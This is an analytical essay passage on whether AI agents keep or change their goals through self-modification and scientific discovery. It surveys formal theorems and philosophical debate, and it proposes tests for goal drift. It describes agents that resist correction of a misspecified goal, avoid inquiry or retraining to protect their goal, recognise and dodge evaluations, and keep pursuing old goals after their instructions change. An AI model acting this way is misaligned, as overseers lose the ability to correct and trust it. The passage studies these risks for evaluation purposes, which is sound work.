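*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument as a theorem. At each step in the paper's model, the agent chooses what to do in the world and which utility function to use next. Whether it keeps its original function depends on how it evaluates the future.

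Suppose the mouse agent has 10 studies left and expects each to score 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it rewrote its utility function to give every outcome a score of 1, it would have no reason to work, and its remaining studies would be worth 0 by the original function.

| Type of agent | How it predicts its later actions | Which function it uses to score them | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
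|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Makes no difference here | The one it will have by then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | As if its goal had not changed | Its present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | As its new goal would lead it to act | Its present one | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent has no preference between changing its goal and keeping it, because it wrongly expects to go on working as before, so it might damage its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent satisfies all the premises of the finality argument, and it keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose the best actions by the original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

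The theorem has little bearing on discovery, because its utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, which no finding about mice can make meaningless. It is a reason to think a realistic agent won't *replace* its goal, but it doesn't cover an agent that has to *reinterpret* one. It also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly and knows what each change to itself will do.

Real agents have imperfect world models, so one might take an action that changes its utility function without realizing it. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, worked out how much some imperfections could matter. They found the greatest danger in agents whose choices fall slightly short of the best one. If the shortfall is at most ε and the discount factor is γ, the worst-case loss after t steps is

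ε / γᵗ⁻¹

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), which is the most the agent could have earned. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches 0.027 after 100 steps, and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 900. It grows because the agent discounts later harm. A loss of 0.027 that begins 100 steps from now counts as only 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could accept it. An agent that settles for any action that is good enough runs the same risk.

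Slightly wrong beliefs are less dangerous. An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate world model can lose value, but the worst-case loss doesn't grow with time and is no larger than for a similar agent that cannot modify itself. However, agents in this model change themselves only by deliberate choice, so the result doesn't rule out accidental changes. Tětek and colleagues also assume that nobody corrects the agent, and they don't claim that real agents would do as badly as the worst case.

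### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

The finality argument is easy to confuse with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can *exist* with almost any goal. He excludes goals too complicated for the agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid.

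In one of his arguments, he imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that wants, for example, as many postage stamps as possible. The agent tries to design an AI that will collect stamps in the real world. If it could succeed, an intelligent stamp-collecting AI is possible, whether or not anyone builds one. Someone who denies this has to claim that even a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years couldn't build such an AI.

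Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely over time. People of 50 can love any kind of music, but that doesn't show that someone's taste at 15 will last until then. Similarly, the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every AI lost its original goal as it learned. Armstrong also sets aside the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how the terms in a goal come to refer to things in the world. The mouse agent's discovery disrupts that connection, so his argument doesn't settle what happens to its goal.

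### Tegmark's evidence from people

Tegmark claims that learning is in tension with keeping a goal, and he supports this with evidence from people. He sees no evidence that people above some level of intelligence stop changing their goals, and he suggests that insight may even make such changes more likely.

Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and social influences, so most people never had a well-defined terminal goal. On this view, someone who gives up politics for family life hasn't replaced a terminal goal, but the argument would still apply to an AI whose designers gave it a single utility function. Totschnig reports this reply and partly accepts it.

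This reply defends the finality argument only for agents with a well-defined goal. A trained network usually has no written utility function, and its dispositions may be as jumbled as a person's. If they are, the first premise could be false of the network, and the fact that people change their goals would be relevant evidence after all.

Tegmark's other comparison is weaker. He points out that people understand the "goal" of reproducing that their genes gave them, and deliberately defeat it with birth control. An AI that understood itself might treat its designers' goal the same way. But as Tegmark also says, people were only ever loyal to their own emotional preferences. Most people who use birth control haven't given up a terminal goal of spreading their genes, because they never had one. The comparison shows how training could produce an agent that doesn't share its designers' goal, but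 not how learning could lead an agent that does share the goal to abandon it.

He also asks readers whether, if ants had built them to improve anthills, they would keep doing so after reaching human intelligence. Most readers would probably say no, judging by their own tastes, but an agent that cared only about anthills would have no other interests to turn to. The example of the AI that wants to save souls is more troubling, because that AI's goal fails even if the AI never develops other interests.

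### Whether a new meaning makes a new goal

Totschnig generalizes from cases of this kind. He thinks the finality argument wrongly assumes that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes. He argues that an agent's beliefs determine what its goal means and whether it regards the goal as valid. A goal's meaning can change without reducing the agent's motivation, but a belief that the goal is invalid will change what the agent does only if beliefs of that kind can motivate it.

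Totschnig's argument about meaning applies even to goals stated in technical language. Petersen had suggested that designers might fix the meaning of "paperclip" by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories too. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If the theories behind these terms turned out to be wrong, someone would have to restate the goal or abandon it.

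He compares this with the debate over how to read an old constitution. Suppose a Victorian left money to restore patients' "vital force", which biologists no longer believe in. The trustees can do nothing with the money if they read the will as the donor understood it. They can probably spend it on medical care if they ask what the donor would have written with modern knowledge, but then they have to guess at the donor's wishes.

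The argument shows that any goal *might* need restating, but not that restating it will change what the agent does. The current definition of the metre dates from 1983, and its adoption made no practical difference to anyone measuring a carpet. Similarly, Totschnig is right that no goal is perfectly definite, but for an agent that has to buy a carpet, the remaining vagueness in its goal may never matter.

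Even if a restatement changes what the agent does, a defender of the finality argument can reply that the designers fixed the restatement rule in advance. Let R be a rule that takes any world model M and returns a utility function R(M). When the agent replaces M₁ with M₂, its utility function changes from R(M₁) to R(M₂), but R stays the same. Similarly, if a will leaves a house to "my eldest living grandchild", the heir can change without anybody rewriting the will.

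The theorem about realistic agents then seems to cover the rule. If the agent learns by a fixed method, its history of actions and percepts determines its world model, and therefore R's score for that history. The rule is then a complicated utility function over histories, and a realistic agent would keep it.

Totschnig anticipates the reply that the goal stays "nominally" the same. He answers that nobody can predict what view of the world a superhuman AI will reach, or therefore what it will take its instructions to mean. He concludes that the AI would, for all practical purposes, be deciding on its own goal. But a process can be unpredictable without involving a choice. Few people know the thousandth decimal of pi, yet a computer that prints it hasn't chosen the digit. Totschnig's point is better as a warning to designers, who could fix a rule in advance and still be horrified by the result.

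A stronger reply is that the rule's own concepts could also fail. Suppose the laboratory tells the mouse agent to do what its staff would have wanted if they had known about the three processes. The agent might later make discoveries about minds that cast doubt on the concept of wanting. It would then need a second rule to reinterpret the first, and the concepts in that rule could fail too.

Designers could stop this regress with a purely mathematical rule, such as de Blanc's map between models. The rule uses only the probabilities of states and observations, so a computer can apply it without first interpreting any words. But the rule may carry over the wrong goal, as it did when the corridor agent stopped one cell past the power socket.

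They could also use concepts that are less likely to fail than those in the goal. Suppose the mouse agent's research has a 10 percent chance of overturning "ageing" and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of also overturning "what the staff wanted". The probability that both concepts fail is then only 0.1 percent. An agent with a limited job needs a rule that will last until the job is done, and one extra level may be enough. Nobody can guarantee that the rule will last for an agent that will investigate everything and never stop.

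### When several translations fit equally well

If two translations match the old goal equally well, the finality argument gives the agent no reason to prefer either. The mouse agent had three readings of "slow ageing", and each favoured a different treatment.

The argument can rule out some translations. If the agent took "slow ageing" to mean "grow longer whiskers", it would do badly by all three readings, so it has a reason to reject that translation. But each of the three readings comes out best when judged by its own scores. An agent that adopts "deadliest process" will choose drug X, which scores 50 points by that reading, against 20 for the diet and 0 for drug Y. By "average rate", drug Y scores best, with 27 points to the diet's 20 and drug X's 17. By "fastest process", only the diet scores any points.

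But once the agent adopts a reading, the finality argument applies again. An agent that settled on "average rate" would expect to lose 7 points by switching to "fastest process" and 10 by switching to "deadliest process", so it would have a reason to resist if the laboratory said it had meant the deadliest process all along. Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, which resist correction if their designers specified the original utility function wrongly. A discovery could create the same problem years after the designers thought they had got the goal right, unless the agent stays uncertain about what the goal means until it has asked them.

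### Whether an agent must find its goal worthwhile

Totschnig argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if some higher value supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognized. He considers this argument incontrovertible. Philosophers have located the source of values in the objective world, in reason, in evolution and in the individual's own will. Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal whichever of these views is right.

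The argument is weakest where it moves from judging that a goal lacks support to no longer pursuing it. A woman may realize that she supports her football club only because she grew up near its stadium, and that it is no more deserving than its rivals, and still be miserable when it loses. David Hume held that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If he was right, an AI could consider its goal pointless and pursue it anyway.

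Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Totschnig's conclusion is also hard to accept if values come from the individual's own will, because the AI could will its original goal.

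The argument is more convincing if the agent had a reason for its goal. Suppose the mouse agent slows ageing in mice only because it expects the results to help people, and then finds that they don't. It would stop, but its goal was instrumental, and the finality argument allows instrumental goals to change. A network trained on human writing might also have picked up a tendency to abandon goals it can't defend, but that tendency would come from its training rather than from intelligence alone.

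### Reflection without a discovery

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". *Instrumental intelligence*, or skill at finding means to a given end, is compatible with any goal. But an AI would need *general intelligence*, the broader human kind, to escape human control, and a general intelligence could also reflect on its goals and revise them.

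Müller and Cannon illustrate the dilemma with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the standard argument, this AI can work out that it won't win if somebody switches it off, yet it apparently can't work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider this distinction arbitrary.

Their dilemma concerns reflection on goals in general, so it would apply equally to an AI that never made a discovery. They don't specifically address how a scientific finding affects a goal.

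In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the standard argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could ask whether another goal would be better, but it would judge "better" by its present goal. The Go-playing AI can understand the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, but it rejects the claim because, for this AI, utility means games won. Häggström compares this claim to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which more intelligent agents are less likely to believe.

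He allows exceptions of the kind Bostrom describes. In one, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer obeys, and will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer changes its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

Häggström also admits that he could be wrong about the ordinary cases if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because all three claims would have to be true and philosophers dispute each one. Someone who gave each claim an independent probability of one half would give all three together 12.5 percent. He concedes that his defence is a little circular, since it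 assumes that stable final goals are possible.

The mouse agent's discovery partly supports Müller and Cannon. Even an agent with purely instrumental intelligence has to ask what "slow ageing" means before it can choose between drug X and drug Y. This gives it a reason, unrelated to ethics, to reflect on its terminal goal. But it may reflect only as much as it needs to resume its work, so this reflection is a poor reason to expect it to become more humane.

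The discovery also exposes a gap in Häggström's reply. He says that a superintelligence would judge any new goal by its present one, and that it would understand its final goal more clearly than people understand theirs. After an ontological crisis, the agent may be unable to judge a new goal by its present one, and it may not know what it wants. On the other hand, a scientific finding doesn't provide the moral motive that he thinks is missing. If the mouse agent learns that drug X causes pain, it still needs a reason to care about that pain.

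Häggström suggests picturing an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asking where such paths end. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they can end almost anywhere, whereas the Tall Order implies that they all end at the same goal. Discoveries might eliminate goals such as saving souls, which depend on mistakes, but leave a great many others as possible endpoints.

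### Avoiding a discovery to protect the goal

An agent may prefer not to make a discovery that it expects to change its goal. Normally an agent has no reason to refuse free information, because it can always act as it would have without the information. Bostrom notes that the value of free information is never negative in standard formal models. But this assumes that the agent will still have the same goal when it uses the information.

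Suppose the mouse agent has time for 10 studies and now earns 5 points from each, for a total of 50. It could spend one study, which would earn nothing, on a test of whether ageing is a single process. If it is, the agent can use the result to earn 6 points from each of the other nine studies, or 54 in total. If it isn't, the agent will adopt a new goal, and its nine remaining studies will earn only 1 point each by its present goal. With a probability p of the second result, the test leads to an expected total of

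54(1 − p) + 9p = 54 − 45p

This is more than 50 only if p is below about 9 percent. At any higher probability, an agent that wants to protect its goal should not investigate the question.

Everitt and colleagues describe two similar problems. If designers build a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns, the agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. A realistic agent may also modify itself to stop exploring, because exploratory actions usually look worse than the action it currently rates best. Bostrom observes that a superintelligence in sole control of the world might avoid developing technologies that could threaten its internal stability. It could have the same reason to avoid certain questions.

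The example relies on the discovery changing what the agent wants. If the mouse agent's goal concerns what really happens to the mice, avoiding the test won't help, because that won't make ageing a single process. The agent would do better to learn the truth and prepare a good translation of its goal. It has a reason to avoid the test only if it expects the translation to go badly or expects somebody to retrain it afterwards.

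A badly designed rule for reinterpreting the goal can give an agent another motive to avoid evidence. Suppose the rule scores the mouse agent by whichever reading of "slow ageing" the agent ends up believing. The best treatment scores 50 points under "deadliest process", 27 under "average rate" and 20 under "fastest process". The agent then gains by avoiding any evidence, including its designers' answers, that might lead it away from "deadliest process". Doing so would bias its research, even though it followed the rule perfectly. Scoring outcomes by what the designers meant, whatever the agent comes to believe, removes this motive, but only if they meant something definite.

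How much capability an agent loses by avoiding inquiry depends on which questions it avoids. The mouse agent could ignore cosmology and hardly do any worse. But its whole job is to experiment on ageing, and those experiments are the most likely to overturn the concept of "the rate of ageing". If it never measured the three processes separately, it couldn't find out that drug X halves the speed of the deadliest one. Delay would reduce its capability much less than avoidance, since the agent could work on other questions until the laboratory had decided what it wanted.

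Laboratories would probably also select against avoidance, even if they never noticed it, because an agent that avoids important questions makes fewer discoveries. The agents they kept would be the most likely to face an ontological crisis.

### Discoveries by present systems

In 2020, Totschnig attributed the apparent stability of existing systems to their narrowness. A self-driving car, for example, could learn only about traffic, so it could never come to see its goal differently. That explanation is dated, since some systems now make discoveries. Examples include the program that searches datasets for surprising hypotheses and the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026.

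These cases count against a very strong version of Tegmark's claim, that any capable discovery would disturb the task. But people set the terms of these tasks, and the discoveries don't change them. A proof can be new and surprising while using every definition as given in the problem. Even a failed proof needn't change the task, because an impossible goal can still have a clear meaning. Armstrong describes an agent told to disprove a basic rule of classical logic. It would quickly see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and it could keep trying.

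A mathematical discovery can also make a new goal necessary. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and found that it would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't. Mathematicians had to replace the idea that every condition defines a set. A system assigned to catalogue the sets that the old idea allowed would have needed a new task, and today its users would probably give it one before it had to write its own.

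## Testing whether an exploring agent keeps its goal

Theory can't settle what a particular agent will do, so an evaluator has to watch its choices. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In *motivation drift*, an agent comes to want something different, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. In *representation drift*, it comes to see the world differently, as when someone decides that cows are pets and deserve the same protection. These correspond roughly to replacing a goal and reinterpreting one.

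Herd and colleagues warn that if designers fix a goal by hand to stop an agent from acquiring new ones, the agent is also less able to use its intelligence to interpret that goal as its world model changes. An evaluator therefore has to test the same version of an agent both for new goals and for misinterpretation of the original goal.

### Removing the exploration bonus

One test is to remove the exploration bonus and compare the agent's behavior on its task before and after. If the agent plans with an explicit utility function, its next plan will ignore novelty. But deleting the bonus after training won't change how a trained network acts unless the bonus was one of its inputs, so the evaluator needs another agent to compare the network with.

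The best comparison for the mouse agent is a twin with the same design, tasks and amount of training, but no bonus. The evaluator gives both agents problems in which surprising experiments are useless, and counts how many they run. Suppose 30 of every 100 experiments the mouse agent runs are of this kind, compared with 10 for its twin. If the difference also appears in other pairs of agents, the bonus probably explains it. A single pair isn't enough, because two networks with identical training can differ by chance.

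If the twin never learns the task, as happened to the agent without a bonus in DoorKey, the evaluator can train the mouse agent further without the bonus and see whether it runs fewer useless experiments.

Forbes and colleagues came close to running this test when they phased out the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the fall in their agents' scores doesn't show whether the agents had come to value novelty. To find that out, somebody would have to count how often the agents gave up points to visit useless new places.

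If the mouse agent and its twin both ran 10 useless experiments, the bonus would have had no visible effect on these problems. Both agents might still have a taste for discovery, since training on the task alone can produce one. The result also wouldn't carry over to a larger successor, which the designers would have to test separately because it would be a different network with its own training.

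### Selling useless information

A more direct test is to offer the agent information that can't help with its task, and deduct a known number of task points if it accepts. Suppose the laboratory offers the mouse agent reports from other laboratories on these terms. It has set up the problem so that it knows how much each report would add to the agent's expected score. For each report, it raises the deduction until the agent declines, and records the largest deduction the agent accepted.

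| Points the report would add | Agent with a sound estimate | Agent with a taste for information | Agent that overestimates usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 11 | 12 |

For the report worth 4 points, the curious agent gives up 7 points and the overestimating agent gives up 6, so they look similar. The useless report distinguishes them, because curiosity adds about the same number of points to what an agent will give up for any report, whereas this kind of overestimate grows with the report's usefulness.

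Suppose the laboratory then offers 20 useless reports at 2 points each, during a run in which the agent could earn 200 points. The curious agent buys them all, giving up 40 points, or 20 percent of its task reward. At 4 points each, it would buy none and would seem uninterested in information, so the laboratory has to try several point amounts.

An agent might also give up 3 points for a useless report because it wrongly believes that whisker growth will help it choose a drug. The laboratory can check this by offering the report after the last treatment, when the information can no longer help the agent raise its score. A curious agent will still give up the 3 points, but one that was only mistaken will decline the report.

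This test works only if the agent has no later use for what it learns. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) models curiosity as depending on how likely a person is to need the knowledge. Similarly, an agent that keeps its memory between jobs has a good reason to buy a report it may use later. The laboratory therefore has to erase the agent's memory after the job, and the agent has to know in advance that this will happen. Offering a blank report at the same price would also help, because a language model may simply accept whatever a user offers.

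Economists have run a version of this test on people. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) measured what people would pay for information about a school they had no chance of getting into. About 17 percent would still pay something, and they also tended to pay more in another of the experiments.

Nobody is known to have run a version of this test in which an AI agent must give something up to gain knowledge. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies the follow-up questions language models ask users and whether people find them useful. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents without a task took up inquiries of their own, and one incorrectly predicted its own next action. These agents had nothing else to do, so they gave up very little by inquiring, which makes the study weak evidence about what an agent would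 sacrifice for knowledge.

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in one evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how its scorer worked. Knowing this can help an agent score higher, so even an agent that cares only about its score has a reason to learn it. The agents therefore appear to have sought the information for the task, and the finding doesn't show that they valued discovery for its own sake. It would be better evidence of that if agents gave up points to learn about a scorer that would never score them again.

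If an agent refuses to make useless reports when it must give up 2 points for each, it values each one at less than 2 points. A more capable agent with the same taste may still make them, because capability reduces the number of points it must give up per discovery. Suppose the agent values each useless discovery at half a point. It makes none when each requires giving up 2 points, but a more capable successor might need to give up only 0.1 points for each, and would then make as many as it could. The laboratory would lose 100,000 points if it made a million of them. A capable agent might also recognise the test and decline the reports to avoid retraining.

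### Changing a concept in the instructions

A third test is to teach the agent that a concept in its instructions refers to two different things, or to nothing. Suppose a gardening agent has to look after "redroot", a plant the evaluator invented so that no model can have read about it. The evaluator records what the agent does in 20 familiar situations, such as frost or slugs, and in 20 unfamiliar ones. The agent then reads evidence that redroot is two species, one of which strangles the other, and goes through all 40 situations again.

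The agent's choices in the familiar situations shouldn't change, since both species need protection from frost. In some unfamiliar situations, such as flower beds where only one species can survive, the instruction no longer determines what to do. The agent should then ask, or at least report that it has made a choice. If it saves the same species every time without reporting the choice, it has reinterpreted its goal, even if it makes no mistakes in the familiar situations.

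An evaluator could test what the agent does when its goal refers to something that doesn't exist. For example, the evaluator could tell the agent to cure "leaf fade" and then let it learn that there is no such disease, because the leaves just turn brown in autumn. De Blanc wrote that an agent has to resolve such an ontological crisis before it can make plans. A language model may produce a plan anyway, so the evaluator has to check whether it keeps spraying the leaves.

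Two more copies of the agent make the results easier to interpret. One reads the same evidence with the species' names swapped. If the agent always saves the species that the article mentions first, its new interpretation depends on the wording. The other copy reads an unrelated article of the same length, because reading and conversation can themselves change what a model says and does.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They asked six models for their views on 51 questions about political topics such as gun control, and also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a view. The models then either read texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own research on the web. Afterwards they answered the questions and did the tasks again. The table gives the percentage of views and actions that changed.

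| Model | Views, after research | Views, after reading | Actions, after research | Actions, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.6 | 18.4 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 13.0 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

Research is the closest of these activities to discovery, and it changed every model's stated views less than reading did. But it changed actions more than stated views in five of the six models, so an evaluator who only interviewed an agent could miss much of the effect.

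Argument had a larger effect on some models. In a separate experiment on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions after debating another model, and 72.7 percent when the other model tried to persuade it with information. A model can change its opinion without changing its goal, for example by dropping a policy after learning that it doesn't work. Models may also answer differently when asked the same question twice, which is another reason to include the copy that reads an unrelated article.

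Nobody is known to have run the redroot kind of test. The closest test is *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026), which gives an agent many tools that do the same job and silently changes which ones work. An agent does badly if it keeps using the tools that used to work. But the meaning of the agent's goal doesn't change, so the test measures whether an agent can give up a habit, not whether it can reinterpret an instruction.

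Passing the redroot test would show that an agent can notice an ambiguity and ask about it. It would be weaker evidence of how a more capable agent would handle its own discoveries. The evaluator wrote the finding used in the test and knew which situations it made ambiguous, but evaluators can't do that for a discovery nobody has made yet. An agent may also trust its own discovery more than an article it is given, and so see less reason to ask.

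### Running the agent for a long time

The fourth test is to run the agent for a long time and measure how well it sticks to its original goal. Researchers have run versions of this test repeatedly, nearly always with goals stated in a prompt.

An evaluator should count how many chances an agent had to depart from its goal, as well as measuring how long it ran. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own work. Repeated mistakes can also lengthen a run, so that a task needing 20 operations takes 80.

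Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. They prompted each model either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, they then used emails and news reports to pressure it towards the other goal, without ever ordering it to switch. The drift score compares each run with one without pressure. A model that normally put 80 percent of its money into shares that fit its goal, but only 60 percent under pressure, would score 0.2.

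Across 20 runs per model, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A firmer prompt, which told the model that this was its "one and only goal", greatly reduced the drift.

Another of their experiments is closer to the worry about curiosity because it tests whether models start treating a means as an end. The prompt told the models to pursue profit for a while in order to cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal with hardly any drift even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The models failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

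The models seem to have drifted by repeating the pattern of their own earlier replies, so the drift doesn't necessarily mean that they had come to value profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the amount of nonsense. However, most of the correlations behind the repetition explanation were not statistically significant.

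Newer models drift less when tested alone. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with a firm prompt, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had the other models take over GPT-4o mini's portfolio after it had drifted from the goal, along with the record of its actions. Many continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. An agent that keeps its goal when tested alone may therefore still lose it when it continues another agent's research in a laboratory.

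*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent figures. Its agents built video games from written specifications, in runs of about 1,000 model calls that typically lasted hours. A language model judged whether a sample of each agent's actions still served the task, and the share that did was 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 99.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 96.1 percent for Kimi K3. On the largest games, Kimi K3's share was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5 percent. If its goal had weakened over time, one would expect the lowest share in the last quarter.

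GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely towards the end of the largest games, but nearly all of the unplanned work still served the goal, so it was mostly its instrumental goals that changed. But nothing in these runs pushed the agents towards another goal, so the figures mostly show that they could remember what they were doing.

Some apparent changes of goal have simpler causes. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep working until they have completed a requested number of items. In one set of tasks, agents with standard control software never finished. Software that tracked the remaining work raised success to between 25 and 50 percent, so the failures were at least partly due to poor tracking of progress.

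Stored memories can also mislead an agent. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about a user's preferences, such as a concern with costs. The models then applied these preferences to unrelated actions. The rate of degraded actions was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. An agent that will work for months should therefore be tested with months of notes in its memory.

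### Goals that came from training

Arike and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, and they point out that a goal acquired in training may behave differently. A taste for discovery would most likely be acquired in training.

The closest evidence comes from *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three coding agents a written rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, while the code contained comments arguing for the opposite. Each agent handled 12 requests in a row, and the researchers ran each experiment 10 times.

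When the rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency, it rarely broke the rule. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon a rule more readily if it conflicts with a value they hold strongly. Exceptions included Haiku 4.5, which hardly ever broke either rule, and Grok Code Fast 1, which gave up privacy under pressure.

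If this pattern holds generally, an instruction to stick to the task might not restrain a trained-in taste for discovery for long. But 12 requests is a short run, and the agents may have had a better reason to break the rule than their own values. Some comments claimed that auditors or lawyers had forbidden what the rule required, so an agent could reasonably have inferred that its employer had changed its mind. The experiment also measured how long agents followed a written rule that conflicted with a trained-in value, not how long the value itself lasted. No known study has measured that directly over a long run.

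There is also little evidence on how to make goals last. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers two proposals: dividing a long task into parts that are easier to supervise, and training agents to check periodically whether they are still on course. The literature it cites includes no benchmark that tests whether either one preserves a goal over hours or days.

A more capable agent that stayed on its task for a month would show that it can keep a goal in mind and resist the distractions it met. But it might not have made any discovery that put the goal's meaning in doubt. It might also have a different goal and be doing the task because that is useful for now.

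Persistence can be a fault when an agent is given a new goal. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the prompt partway through some runs, and both Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. Both would have scored excellently on a test that measured only adherence to the original goal. An evaluator should therefore change the instructions late in some runs and check that the agent follows the new ones.
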